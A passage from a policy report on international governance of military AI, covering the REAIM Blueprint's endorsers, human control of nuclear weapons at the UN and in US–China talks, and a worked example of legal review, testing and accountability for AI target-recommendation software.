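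Another likely explanation for the American vote is that the United States opposes UN control of AI in general. In comments on a broader resolution about military AI, it told the committee that it would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". This cannot explain the French and British votes, because neither country voted against the broader resolution in committee. RSIS suggested that nuclear-armed states feared the expectations that even a non-binding text can create. This fits resolution 80/23, because a government that went beyond repeating a sentence about human control and published a policy on putting it into practice would invite questions about which systems the policy covered.

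Russia's objections were more fundamental. It argued that separating AI in nuclear systems from the wider strategic balance was counterproductive, that states with nuclear weapons should discuss the subject mainly among themselves, and that the initiative was premature. It also said that without agreed definitions of AI and human control, states could interpret any commitment differently. This point is correct, and it applies equally to the sentence Russia put in its own report a few months later.

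According to RSIS's summary, China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear powers. Pakistan thought the resolution neglected risks outside command systems and overlooked how much states differ in how they run those systems and what they disclose. India wanted more discussion of terms that states understand differently, and did not want to stigmatise a whole technology.

Some supporters were dissatisfied too. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition in order to win over the nuclear powers, which "still elected to turn their back". Switzerland welcomed the resolution but said it did not address what is particular about human control of nuclear weapons or set out concretely how the work should continue. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), an Indian think-tank commentary, called the resolution a cautious step still limited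 by rivalry and uneven commitments.

### The 2026 treaty review and the US–China talks

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members review it at a conference about every five years. The 2026 conference ended without consensus on an outcome document, according to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), a paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The members therefore adopted no common position on AI, and the positions in the American, Russian and French governments' reports remain national ones. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce human control.

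New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, had expired in February with no successor. Perry World House nevertheless thought there might be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field, and has started a project to find measures that China and the United States might both accept.

Resolution 80/23 put the subject on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly session that opened in September 2026. States can go further at that session but are not obliged to. It was still under way in early December, and it is unclear whether it will add anything to the 2025 demand.

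Xi and President Donald Trump discussed AI twice that autumn. At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) considered AI a risk the two countries share, but saw competition getting in the way.

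The second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, seemed to produce more. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the television channel CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The extent of the agreement depends on the account:

- Bessent's own words, in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), were that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes.
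- AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) has it as military decisions that use AI.
- Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, described an understanding that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, and noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

The three versions are very different rules. Requiring human involvement in every military decision that uses AI would affect routine logistics, while banning machines from launching major strikes on their own would leave most current practice unchanged. All three would cover a nuclear strike, but none mentions nuclear weapons specifically, and a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. The single sentence from November 2024 is still the more precise commitment between the two countries on nuclear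 weapons.

### Did the Seoul clause influence any of this?

There is little sign that the Blueprint influenced later statements on human control. Neither resolution 80/23 nor the joint explanation by France, the United Kingdom and the United States mentions it. In the resolution's preamble, the Assembly took note of the American–Chinese affirmation and of French and British policy. It quoted the phrase "informing and executing sovereign decisions", which also appears in the Blueprint, but attributed it to France and the United Kingdom. In its report to the treaty review, France referred back to August 2022 rather than to Seoul.

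The other statements are similar to the clause but worded differently. The American report of 2026 closely follows the Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, including the phrase "human in the loop" and the reference to the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The British promise of "human political control" dates from June 2022. At Seoul, these three countries repeated a policy they had already settled.

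Direct diplomacy between Washington and Beijing is a simpler explanation for the affirmation by Biden and Xi than the summit held shortly before it. American officials had been urging China to make such a declaration since at least May 2024, and China had declined to endorse the Blueprint.

Pakistan is the nuclear-armed state most likely to have been influenced by the Blueprint. It had no known position in March 2024, endorsed the Blueprint that September and later defended a similar principle at the UN. But the only evidence of influence is the order of events, and Pakistan's phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. India's two statements are easier to link to Mexico's resolution than to the Blueprint, since India made the first while explaining its vote and the second about two months after the Assembly had asked for published policies.

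REAIM may have had a less direct effect through resolution 79/239, the UN text on military AI that South Korea and the Netherlands pursued after the summit. Pakistan and Russia submitted their comments in response to that resolution, which gave governments a reason to put their views in writing, whatever they thought of the clause. REAIM itself did not build on the clause, as Pathways to Action, the outcome of the 2026 summit, has no nuclear provision.

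### What can outsiders check?

Anyone can check what a government said and when, how it voted, and whether it has published the kind of policy the Assembly requested. Members of Congress can also cite Section 1638 as a standard when they question American officials, though much of the answer would be secret. These checks help catch a state that quietly weakens its wording.

These statements reveal almost nothing about the command systems. Outsiders cannot tell which functions a government counts as part of a nuclear decision, how many of its warnings pass through AI, or whether the people who receive those warnings have time to question them. Su and colleagues pointed out that the structure of these systems is opaque and varies from country to country. Two governments could therefore make the same promise and mean different arrangements. Russia reports that human judgement plays a decisive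 role, but no inspector can visit its command posts to check this.

Governments may also be mistaken about their own systems. RSIS warned that an adversary could tamper with a model's training data so that the model ignores particular threats, and that the fault could stay hidden until a crisis. Su and colleagues cited a similar worry from Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyber governance, who thought opaque AI in nuclear control systems would complicate decisions and make people doubt the system's output in an emergency.

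## Which states endorsed the Blueprint, and why did others not?

Most of the known endorsers of the Blueprint are the United States and its allies, although Pakistan, Kenya and Switzerland also endorsed it. The organisers did not invite Russia. China, India and Israel attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint, and none of the three appears to have given a public reason. Most explanations are therefore inferences from what they said about other texts.

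### How many states endorsed, and how many did not?

Of the 96 countries at the summit, 61 endorsed the Blueprint and 35 did not, though much of the press put the second figure lower. Lee reported for Reuters that China was among "roughly 30" countries that sent a representative but did not back the document. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) and the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) also gave a figure of about 30. That figure may come from subtracting the 61 endorsers from the "over 90 states" that South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted at the ministerial roundtable. It may also be a result of rounding, because Reuters had only "about 60" endorsers to work with. GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) rounded to 60 out of 100, which would leave 40.

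The figure of 35 is correct only if every endorser sent a delegation. That is likely, because states endorsed the text at the closing session, but the ministry did not say so.

Some of the 35 delegations that did not endorse the Blueprint may have lacked authority from their capitals to endorse anything that week, so Communications of the ACM's *Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive* should not have described all 35 as having refused. The text stayed open for them to join later, but few seem to have done so. RSIS wrote of "more than 60" endorsers in January 2025 and used the same phrase 13 months later (RSIS, 2026).

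### Which endorsers can be named?

The ministry's outcome statement gives the number of endorsing states but not their names, and a full official list is hard to find. A Korea Herald article on Daum printed nine names that the ministry gave the press: South Korea, the United States, Japan, France, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Sweden, Pakistan and Ukraine. DW also named Germany, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada named Canada, Kenyan Foreign Policy's *Kenya Backs 'Blueprint' for AI Use in Military* (2024) confirmed Kenya, and *International Guidelines for Military AI* listed Australia. RSIS named Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines, which brings the number of named states to 16. The Netherlands, a co-host, almost certainly endorsed the Blueprint too.

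The table compares these 16 with the official list for the Call to Action (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). A blank cell in the last column means only that the sources named no state from that region.

| Region | Call to Action, 2023 (57 entries) | Blueprint, 2024 (16 of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, Türkiye and the South Caucasus | 35, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom | France, Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom |
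| North America | Canada, United States | Canada, United States |
| Asia | China, Japan, Malaysia, Mongolia, Singapore, South Korea | Brunei, Japan, Pakistan, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea |
| Middle East | Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Palestine, Qatar, Yemen | |
| Africa | Morocco, Rwanda, Tunisia, Zimbabwe | Kenya |
| Latin America | Chile, Ecuador, El Salvador | |
| Oceania | Australia | Australia |

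Ten of the 16 are the United States, five other NATO members, and four other US treaty allies (Australia, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea). The share among all 61 may be quite different, because ministries and journalists tend to mention well-known countries. The 2023 list is a better guide to the kinds of countries REAIM attracts. It included 29 of the 32 countries that belonged to NATO by the time of the Seoul summit (all but Albania, Hungary and Iceland), and about three-fifths of the countries on it were European, using the table's broad definition of Europe.

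The states that endorsed the Blueprint included three of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, four of the nine nuclear-armed states, and Ukraine, which was using AI-enabled drones against Russia at the time. But China, India and Russia, which have three of the world's largest armed forces, did not endorse it.

### Who joined and who left after 2023?

Sources also disagree about how many endorsed the Call to Action. Ynetnews (2023), an Israeli news site, reported "over 60", Reuters "around 60" and RSIS "more than 50". The Dutch list, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), has 57 entries. Its title presumably includes "Territories" because one entry is Palestine, which the Netherlands did not recognise as a state.

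The number of endorsers rose from 57 in 2023 to 61 for the Blueprint. China and Malaysia were on the 2023 list but did not endorse the Blueprint; Malaysia's absence is inferred from an RSIS count in January 2025, which did not include it among the three Southeast Asian endorsers. At most 55 of the 61 endorsers were therefore on the earlier list, and at least six were new. Five of the new endorsers can be named: Brunei, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine.

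Kenya's endorsement is no surprise, because it had since become a co-host and had held the African consultation in Nairobi. Pakistan's is more interesting, because Pakistan has nuclear weapons and the Blueprint, unlike the 2023 text, has a clause about them. Pakistan had not endorsed the 2023 text, even though it was easier to accept.

### Southeast Asia

A country's involvement in the preparations did little to predict whether it would endorse the Blueprint. Singapore hosted the Asian consultation, co-hosted the summit and sent its defence minister. By January 2025, Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines were the only endorsers among the ten countries that then made up the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed Australia, China, India, Indonesia and Japan among the participants in the Singapore consultation. Australia and Japan later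 endorsed the Blueprint, but China, India and Indonesia did not.

The Philippines sent Charles Jose, a foreign affairs undersecretary, to speak at the ministerial roundtable. *PH Renews Commitment to Promoting Rules-based Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Department of Foreign Affairs, presented the country's participation as support for fair access to AI and for rules governing it. Both themes suit a small military power with a much stronger neighbour.

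Harjani, who wrote the RSIS commentary, thought Singapore should first bring in more of its neighbours, but did not explain why they had held back. The commentary describes two features of the region that may be relevant. One is the superpower rivalry there, which could make a government wary of a text that the United States had backed and China had not. The other is ASEAN's habit of not interfering in its members' internal affairs, which Harjani expected to make measures such as legal reviews difficult. Neither explains why Malaysia endorsed the Call to Action but not the Blueprint, since it faced the same rivalry and belonged to ASEAN both times. Malaysia may have objected to something in the new text, or it may not have got round to endorsing it.

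### Why was Russia missing?

The organisers left Russia out of the summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW. Communications of the ACM therefore wrongly listed Russia among the participating countries that refused to back the Blueprint.

Excluding Russia meant that the summit included only one side of the war in which armies were using AI most visibly. CENJOWS's *AI in Warfare*, an article from an Indian defence think tank, described how Russia and Ukraine had both fitted reconnaissance drones with AI-powered cameras and sensors and used AI to process battlefield data. The exclusion also gave Russian diplomats an easy argument that REAIM does not represent everyone.

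Russia would probably not have endorsed the Blueprint even if it had been invited, since the objections it later raised at the UN to terms about human involvement would apply equally to the Blueprint's principle on that subject.

### What did China say?

China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 but did not endorse the Blueprint, although its delegation attended the ministerial roundtable in Seoul. Ma Shengkun, a deputy director general in the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led the delegation. *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reported Ma as saying that all countries, and major powers in particular, should use military AI prudently, respect one another's security concerns, avoid misperception and miscalculation, and prevent an arms race. He also recommended risk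 assessments, staff training and "graded" management, which presumably means stricter handling of riskier systems.

Hardly any of this conflicts with the Blueprint, which warns of arms races and miscalculation in paragraph 3 and mentions training in paragraph 10. The "graded" approach would go further than the Blueprint, which lists five high-impact uses but sets no stricter duties for them.

The day after the summit, Dragon TV, a Shanghai broadcaster, asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning for details of China's attendance (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024*, 2024). Mao said that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation" and that it had set out China's principles: prudence, AI for good, a people-centred approach, agile governance and multilateralism. She pointed to the Global Initiative for AI Governance, which Xi had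 proposed in October 2023, and promised that China would remain "open and constructive". She did not mention the Blueprint. Fox News (2024) remarked that she had not said why China did not back it, but nobody in the published transcript asked her.

Global Times accused foreign media of having "hyped" the story, without disputing that China had stayed out or offering a reason.

China gave no official explanation. The best clue in its own statements is their repeated stress on multilateralism, which China explained more fully at the next summit, in A Coruña in February 2026. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* quotes a foreign ministry readout in which China calls for the United Nations to play "its due role" and for standards "based on broad consensus". China also urges countries to give up the pursuit of absolute military advantage, a remark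 plainly aimed at the United States. The readout is consistent with an objection to REAIM as a forum, but it came 17 months after Seoul, concerned a different text and did not present these views as reasons for declining anything.

### How do analysts explain China's decision?

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada gave two explanations for China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint. First, China wants to build AI into its armed forces as fast as the United States does, but American export controls make advanced chips hard to get, and China is wary of any framework that could slow it further. Second, China has its own channels for shaping the rules, so it had less need of a process it saw as Western. It had already launched the Global Initiative and led a resolution on AI capacity-building that the UN General Assembly adopted in July 2024.

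The competition argument is weaker than it looks, because nothing in the Blueprint would slow a weapons programme. The United States endorsed it and continued its weapons programmes. The restrictions on chips suggest a more specific objection, although the foundation did not make the connection. Paragraph 6, which has no equivalent in the Call to Action, is about keeping harmful military AI from irresponsible actors. A government already cut off from advanced chips could easily read that paragraph as approval of the controls against it.

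The second explanation is harder to accept because China endorsed the 2023 text in the same forum. The Netherlands hosted that summit, the organisers also left Russia out, and the United States used it to launch its own declaration. If China accepted a Western forum then, something else must have changed. One possibility is that the American declaration had become a rival grouping by 2024, and China did not want to help give it standing by endorsing a Blueprint that named it beside UN bodies.

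Some analysts doubt that China prefers multilateral talks on principle. When the United States relaunched its declaration in November 2023, Wang reported in *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join* that observers thought China was more interested in such talks than in limiting its own military options. UN talks on weapons can last for years, so a government can sincerely support them in public without giving up anything in practice. The same criticism applies to other large powers.

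GZERO Media put the nuclear issue in its headline. China cannot have objected to the idea of human control itself, since Xi affirmed it with Biden two months later. But that statement was narrower than the Blueprint's clause, and China had negotiated it directly with the United States instead of adopting a Western pledge. It is reasonable to guess that China disliked the clause's wider scope or the states that wrote it.

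A view from inside China concerns the 2026 text. Jin Liang, a reporter for Beijing Daily, offered several reasons why China had not signed it, which Geopolitechs summarised:

- The principles were vague, including "responsible use" itself.
- The framework could lock in a Western lead and restrict developing countries.
- China was catching up in military AI and needed room to develop it independently.
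- Nobody could verify compliance, so rivals might cheat.
- The text had little binding force and so was of limited value.

Some of these explanations conflict. A text too weak to be worth signing is unlikely to hold back China's technology, unless China thinks voluntary texts become more binding over time. That fear is plausible, since even voluntary texts may have some indirect legal effect. Vagueness is a poor explanation for China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint, because China had endorsed the earlier document, which was vaguer.

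The Blueprint's new content (the nuclear clause, the paragraph on controls and the mention of the American declaration) explains China's change of position between 2023 and 2024 better than a general preference for the UN, which China already had in 2023. Without a statement from China, nobody can tell which of the three additions mattered most, or whether officials saw less to gain the second time.

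### Why did India and Israel stay out?

India attended the summit but endorsed neither REAIM text. The CENJOWS article called this a "wait and watch" approach and noted that India is a beginner in military AI. Its author wanted India to get involved sooner to help write the rules, instead of trying to change them afterwards, as had happened with nuclear agreements. This is the author's opinion, not official policy, and the article wrongly lists China among the Blueprint's endorsers.

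India's government has not explained its decision on the Blueprint, but it did explain its vote on a closely related text, the UN draft resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea put forward. India voted for the draft in November 2024 but abstained on two of its paragraphs. Its Permanent Mission to the UN said in *India’s Explanations of Vote (POST VOTING)* (2024) that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that India "does not accept obligations" under human rights law there, including for military AI.

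This gave India grounds to object to paragraph 7 of the Blueprint, despite the qualifier "as applicable". But human rights cannot fully explain India's decision, because India had also stayed out of the Call to Action, which did not mention them. The UN vote is more revealing than the objection, because India supported a text on the same subject from the same two sponsors within two months of the summit. UN procedure let India abstain on particular paragraphs and record its reservation, whereas a state could only endorse the Blueprint as a whole or not at all.

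Israel also attended the Seoul summit without endorsing the Blueprint, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, and it had declined to endorse the 2023 text too. The Jewish Press (2023) compared that earlier decision with Israel's absence from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its refusal of international inspections at some nuclear sites. The comparison shows a general reluctance to accept outside rules on defence, but unlike the REAIM texts, the treaty is binding and involves inspections.

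By September 2024 Israel had another possible reason not to endorse the Blueprint. The CENJOWS article recounts what six Israeli intelligence officers told journalists about Lavender, the system that proposed people as targets in Gaza. Early in the war it had marked about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and officers spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that it was a man. If Israel had endorsed "appropriate human involvement", it would have had to answer questions about such brief checks. But this can only have reinforced Israel's position, since it declined the Call to Action eight months before the war began.

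### What does an endorsement tell us?

A government could endorse the Blueprint without passing a law, spending money, reporting to anyone or changing its weapons. Ukraine, for example, could endorse it while at war without withdrawing its drones. An endorsement is good evidence that a government was willing to support these principles publicly in September 2024, but weak evidence of anything about its armed forces. That support may also not last, as the United States endorsed the Blueprint but not the 2026 text.

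Non-endorsement is even weaker evidence of conduct. Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, conflated the two when a reporter asked about the countries that had not signed. He said that the world would never be completely on board, then asked how to deal with the fact that "not everyone is complying". Endorsement doesn't guarantee that a country tests its systems carefully or keeps people in charge of them, and a country that stays out may still do both. China's speech in Seoul was close to the Blueprint in content, and India's vote at the UN suggests that some of the resistance was to REAIM's procedure rather than its principles.

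Brekelmans had a practical use for the list of endorsers. In a post quoted by DW, he said that principles and agreements were needed partly "to confront countries that break rules". An endorsement has some value for that purpose even if the state gave up nothing to make it, because other governments, journalists and members of parliament can ask the state what it has done about legal reviews or testing. With China, India, Israel or Russia, which did not endorse the Blueprint, they would have to rely on existing law or on those governments' own statements.

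## What would it take to follow the Blueprint, and have states done so?

To follow the Blueprint in earnest, a defence ministry would have to settle many questions that the text leaves open, such as which data to test on, when to consult lawyers and who is accountable for mistakes. Britain has publicly settled some of them, but under principles it adopted two years before the Seoul summit. Relevant policies in Australia and the United States also predate the Blueprint.

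### An army buys a system that recommends targets

Suppose two countries, A and B, have endorsed the Blueprint and buy the same decision-support system for their armies. The system searches drone footage for enemy vehicles and gives officers a list of possible targets. An officer approves or rejects each target, and another unit carries out any approved strikes. Country A wants to know how the system fails, while Country B mainly wants it in service by spring.

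The table sets out what the Blueprint, as REAIM published it, contains on each step.

| Step | What the Blueprint asks | What it leaves to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Discuss "rigorous" testing protocols; have safeguards against malfunction and bias | Test data, acceptable error rate, who runs the tests |
| Legal review | Encourage effective procedures | Whether this system needs a review, and when to repeat it |
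| Training | Discuss training programmes; have staff who can understand and explain outputs | Length, content and pass mark |
| Human approval | "Appropriate human involvement" | Time and information for each decision |
| Record-keeping | Have staff who can "trace" outputs | What to log, for how long, and who may read it |
| Accountability | Keep humans responsible; discuss accountability frameworks | Which person answers, and to whom |

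On the narrowest reading, a state meets its commitment on these measures by discussing them. The example is based on a stricter reading, under which an endorsing state should have each measure in place.

The supplier's test report looks good. It covers 2,000 vehicles, half military and half civilian. The software flagged 950 of the military vehicles and 50 of the civilian ones, so 95% of its recommendations were correct. Country B accepts the report.

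Country A repeats the test with footage from the district where its troops will operate. Only one vehicle in 20 there is military. Out of 2,000 vehicles, the software flags 95 of the 100 military ones and 95 of the 1,900 civilian ones. Half of its recommendations are now wrong, although the software has not changed and still misjudges 5% of each kind of vehicle.

Both countries have tested the system, and Country B can call its test rigorous because the Blueprint does not define the word. A national rule can be more exact. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a UK Ministry of Defence directive for everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. It requires a project's requirements to describe the conditions in which the system will operate, including how the training and test data are distributed. A British official who relied on the supplier's half-and-half sample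 would have to explain why it resembled the district.

### Legal review under Article 36

Each army may need its lawyers to review the system before using it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". A review can therefore end in approval, refusal or approval with conditions. More than 170 states belong to the protocol, according to Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026).

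Each state reviews its own weapons. During the negotiations in the 1970s, some governments proposed an international review body, but the idea did not win wide support, as the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* recounts.

As of 2019, fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct reviews. The true number may be higher because states tend to keep their reviews secret. Even so, Buchan thought many members of the protocol probably do not meet their obligation.

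One reason is a lack of expertise. Writing for RSIS, Harjani pointed out that only a few countries have the capacity for such reviews, and that the protocol does not explain how to decide whether a weapon is lawful. Reviewers need to know the law and enough engineering to interpret test results. If the army bought the system abroad, they may also need help from a company that would rather not reveal how the system works. A small ministry may lack both the staff for a review and the leverage to get the company's help, and since no outside body checks, it risks little by skipping the review.

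Country B's lawyers decide that the system needs no review because software that produces a list is not a weapon. Buchan would disagree, because a "means" of warfare, on this view, includes equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems would therefore need a review even though people make the final decisions, but software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not. The system in the example is clearly similar to Lavender and Gospel, so it would need a review too.

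The United States has not joined the protocol. It conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy, and only for "weapons or weapon systems". A 1979 US Army definition limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components that directly injure people or damage property. Software that recommends targets arguably does neither. Two endorsers could therefore both encourage legal review in good faith, as paragraph 11 of the Blueprint calls for, while only one of them reviewed such software.

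Buchan also argues that states outside the protocol have a similar duty, because the Geneva Conventions require every state to respect international humanitarian law and ensure that others respect it. In Buchan's view, a state cannot do this without reviewing a new weapon before use, though this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, which starts during research and covers all the international law that binds the state.

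A review of the target system would still be difficult. Developers cannot always explain why a neural network produces a given output, so a good record of telling soldiers from civilians may be what Buchan calls "more luck than judgement". The training data may lack conditions that the army later meets, such as snow. An enemy may also tamper with the system, or change how a school bus looks so that the software mistakes it for a military transport. Reviewers who remain unsure can set conditions, such as allowing the system only in stable and predictable surroundings.

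The hardest problem is that the software keeps changing. Suppose the lawyers approve the January version, and the supplier then retrains the software on recent footage and sends an update every month. The June version has the same name, screen and purpose, but it may make different mistakes. If the system also learns while in use, it may come to differ from the version the lawyers examined even without an update.

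States and lawyers disagree about when to repeat a legal review. Buchan thinks a new one is necessary only after a material change, such as giving a defensive cyber tool the ability to strike back. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Australia's 2024 guide to legal reviews extends the review of autonomous weapons over their whole life, including their time in service. Britain said in 2016 that it would review a system again after any change in its use or capability.

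Extending the supplier's target system from vehicles to people would be a material change on any of these views. Monthly retraining is less clear, because nobody knows whether the system's behaviour has changed until someone tests it. As a workable compromise, the reviewers could set tests and error limits in advance. Updates that passed could go into service, and the rest would go back to the lawyers. Country A does this. After criticism in parliament, Country B finally reviews the January version and files the result, but it installs every later update on the day it arrives. Both governments can now report that they have a legal review procedure, even though Country B's does not cover the later updates.

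Companies have no duty to make sure their products comply with the law of armed conflict, so a ministry that consults its lawyers only at the end may have to choose between an expensive redesign and a system it may not be able to use lawfully.

### Training, approval and records

Country B's operators take the supplier's two-hour course, which teaches them how to use the controls. In Country A, instructors plant false recommendations among the real ones, tell operators how often the system was wrong in the local test, and make them practise with it switched off. The British directive is closer to Country A's training. It calls for training that covers unusual cases, makes teams fall back on other ways of working, and helps users "calibrate their trust" in the system.

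The difference affects who is killed once the system is in use. In the district with 2,000 vehicles, the software recommended 190 targets, 95 of them civilian. If Country A's officers recognise 80% of the civilian vehicles, 19 stay on the approved list. If Country B's hurried officers recognise only 20%, 76 stay. A person approved every strike in both countries, so both governments can claim "appropriate human involvement". Country A's result is still terrible, which suggests that its commanders should have acted on their own test and kept the system out of that district.

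Something similar may have happened in the war in Iran. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an American strike on a school, allegedly based on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people overseeing it missed the error. A UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a potential war crime. The United States had endorsed the Blueprint. If the reports are right, human approval was in place but did not protect the school, though one contested case cannot show how often such approval fails.

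States that endorsed the Blueprint have not necessarily decided what they expect of the person who approves an AI recommendation. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, published Australian doctrine does not yet set the standard a commander must meet when AI has written the recommendation and the whole process takes less than 90 seconds.

Records determine what anyone can find out later. Country B stores the coordinates of each target and the name of the officer who approved it. Country A also stores the software version, the footage, the reasons the system displayed, and how long the officer looked at them. When software is updated monthly, an investigator needs the version number to rerun the right program on the same footage. Under the British directive, teams working on systems that advise an operator should identify what other sources of information the operator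 has. This matters because an officer who also had a scout's report was in a very different position from one who had only the list.

Now suppose that one of the vehicles was a bus, and the strike killed its passengers. Country A had named a senior officer in advance as responsible for accepting the system's risks. Its investigators find that an update four days earlier had made the software worse at recognising buses, and that this officer had waived the usual tests to save time. Country B's investigators learn only that an officer approved the target in line with procedure, and they close the case. Both governments maintain that humans remain responsible, as the Blueprint says they must, but only Country A can identify who was responsible.

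### What have endorsing states done since Seoul?

Britain, one of the summit's co-hosts, issued its directive in November 2024, two months after the summit. It is binding on ministry staff, which makes it much stricter than the Blueprint. Staff must take legal advice at the start of an AI project and at relevant later stages. They must analyse the hazards that AI introduces, and halt development or use if severe harm is occurring, until they can manage the risk. The greater the ethical risk, the more senior the person who has to approve it:

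| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry concerned, which may delegate the decision |

Each major part of the ministry must also appoint a responsible AI senior officer and provide an annual statement on AI ethics, backed by evidence that others can audit.

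The directive allows teams to adapt requirements that they cannot meet, provided they assess and manage the extra risk. Its cover note calls it in many ways "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet.

A year later, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) described the ministry's own implementation as "at a formative stage". Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the submarine agency, had nominated a senior officer, and more than half of the ministry's component organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Skills and data management remained weak. The paper is the ministry's high-level overview of its own work, so it is better evidence of new posts and procedures than of how any particular system performs.

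The UK Ministry of Defence receives some outside scrutiny. An ethics panel that includes academics and critics advises it, but the panel had not met for ten months before its December session, according to the ministry's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025). *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, June 2026) examined the practical difficulties of applying the directive. The ministry has produced a guide for its suppliers, with templates and lists of required evidence. The law firm Burges Salmon highlighted the guide's emphasis on assurance as a recurring process, which suits software that changes every month.

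Spending is also growing. Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and in August 2026 it signed an agreement that lets it train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. In October 2026, Cole and Wilkinson still thought the new government needed to invest in mandatory testing and in transparency about implementation.

Little of this seems to come from the Seoul summit. The directive implements five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Its passage on international partners mentions NATO but not REAIM. These principles resemble the Blueprint's closely enough to suggest that the REAIM texts drew on national and NATO policy, rather than the other way round. The British rules go further on one point, because they rest on "meaningful human control",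 a phrase the Blueprint does not use.

Australia's guide to legal reviews came out in April 2024, five months before the summit. A more recent Australian policy on military AI draws on British and American models and makes the Defence AI Centre responsible for governance, but it contains little about compliance, monitoring, resources or reporting.

The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a detailed plan for implementing them in 2022, so its main work on responsible use also predates the Blueprint. The Trump administration announced its own AI strategy in January 2026 and in February declined to endorse the Blueprint's successor.

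South Korea and the Netherlands followed up the summit by pursuing a UN resolution, but that doesn't show how either country's forces choose or test software. Both governments had worked on legal reviews well before Seoul. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland explained in a joint paper that a state reviewing a missile system must also consider its targeting sensor. In 2022 South Korea joined Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States in proposing principles and good practices, including for legal reviews, at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. Some states were therefore already exchanging good practices when paragraph 11 of the Blueprint encouraged them to do so.

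It is therefore hard to credit the Blueprint with any of these policies. It may have helped officials who wanted to keep such work going, or given governments new to the subject a list to start from, but such effects would leave little public evidence.

### Does a voluntary text do any good?

In a January 2025 RSIS commentary, Harjani complained that the Blueprint came without guidance, money or an institution to carry it out. The commentary suggested that the five co-hosts could each run a working group on one subject, that endorsers could pay the REAIM Global Commission to support implementation, and that regional consultations could become permanent. It added that governments might be more willing to fund a regional body than a global one because they would have more influence over it.

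Writing for the Carnegie Council, Rosen argued that experience with drones suggests policy guidance, rules of engagement and codes of conduct may restrain armed forces more effectively than law does, and that governments can write these by themselves. The British directive supports this view. But Britain has a large ministry with its own AI centre, lawyers and research laboratory, and after a year it still called its progress formative. A country with few defence lawyers would need the help that Harjani described.

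The Blueprint also has no monitoring, so Country B can stay on the list indefinitely. Governments have a fair reason to resist intrusive checks, since details of a targeting system would help an enemy deceive it, but they could still publish a good deal. Rosen suggested national strategies, redacted versions of classified policies, and case studies. Tess Bridgeman, a former legal adviser to the US National Security Council, told Rosen's panel in Seoul that transparency also helps armed forces, because people adopt systems faster when they trust them. Each endorser could state once a year how many AI systems it had reviewed, refused and approved with conditions, without revealing how to fool a sensor.

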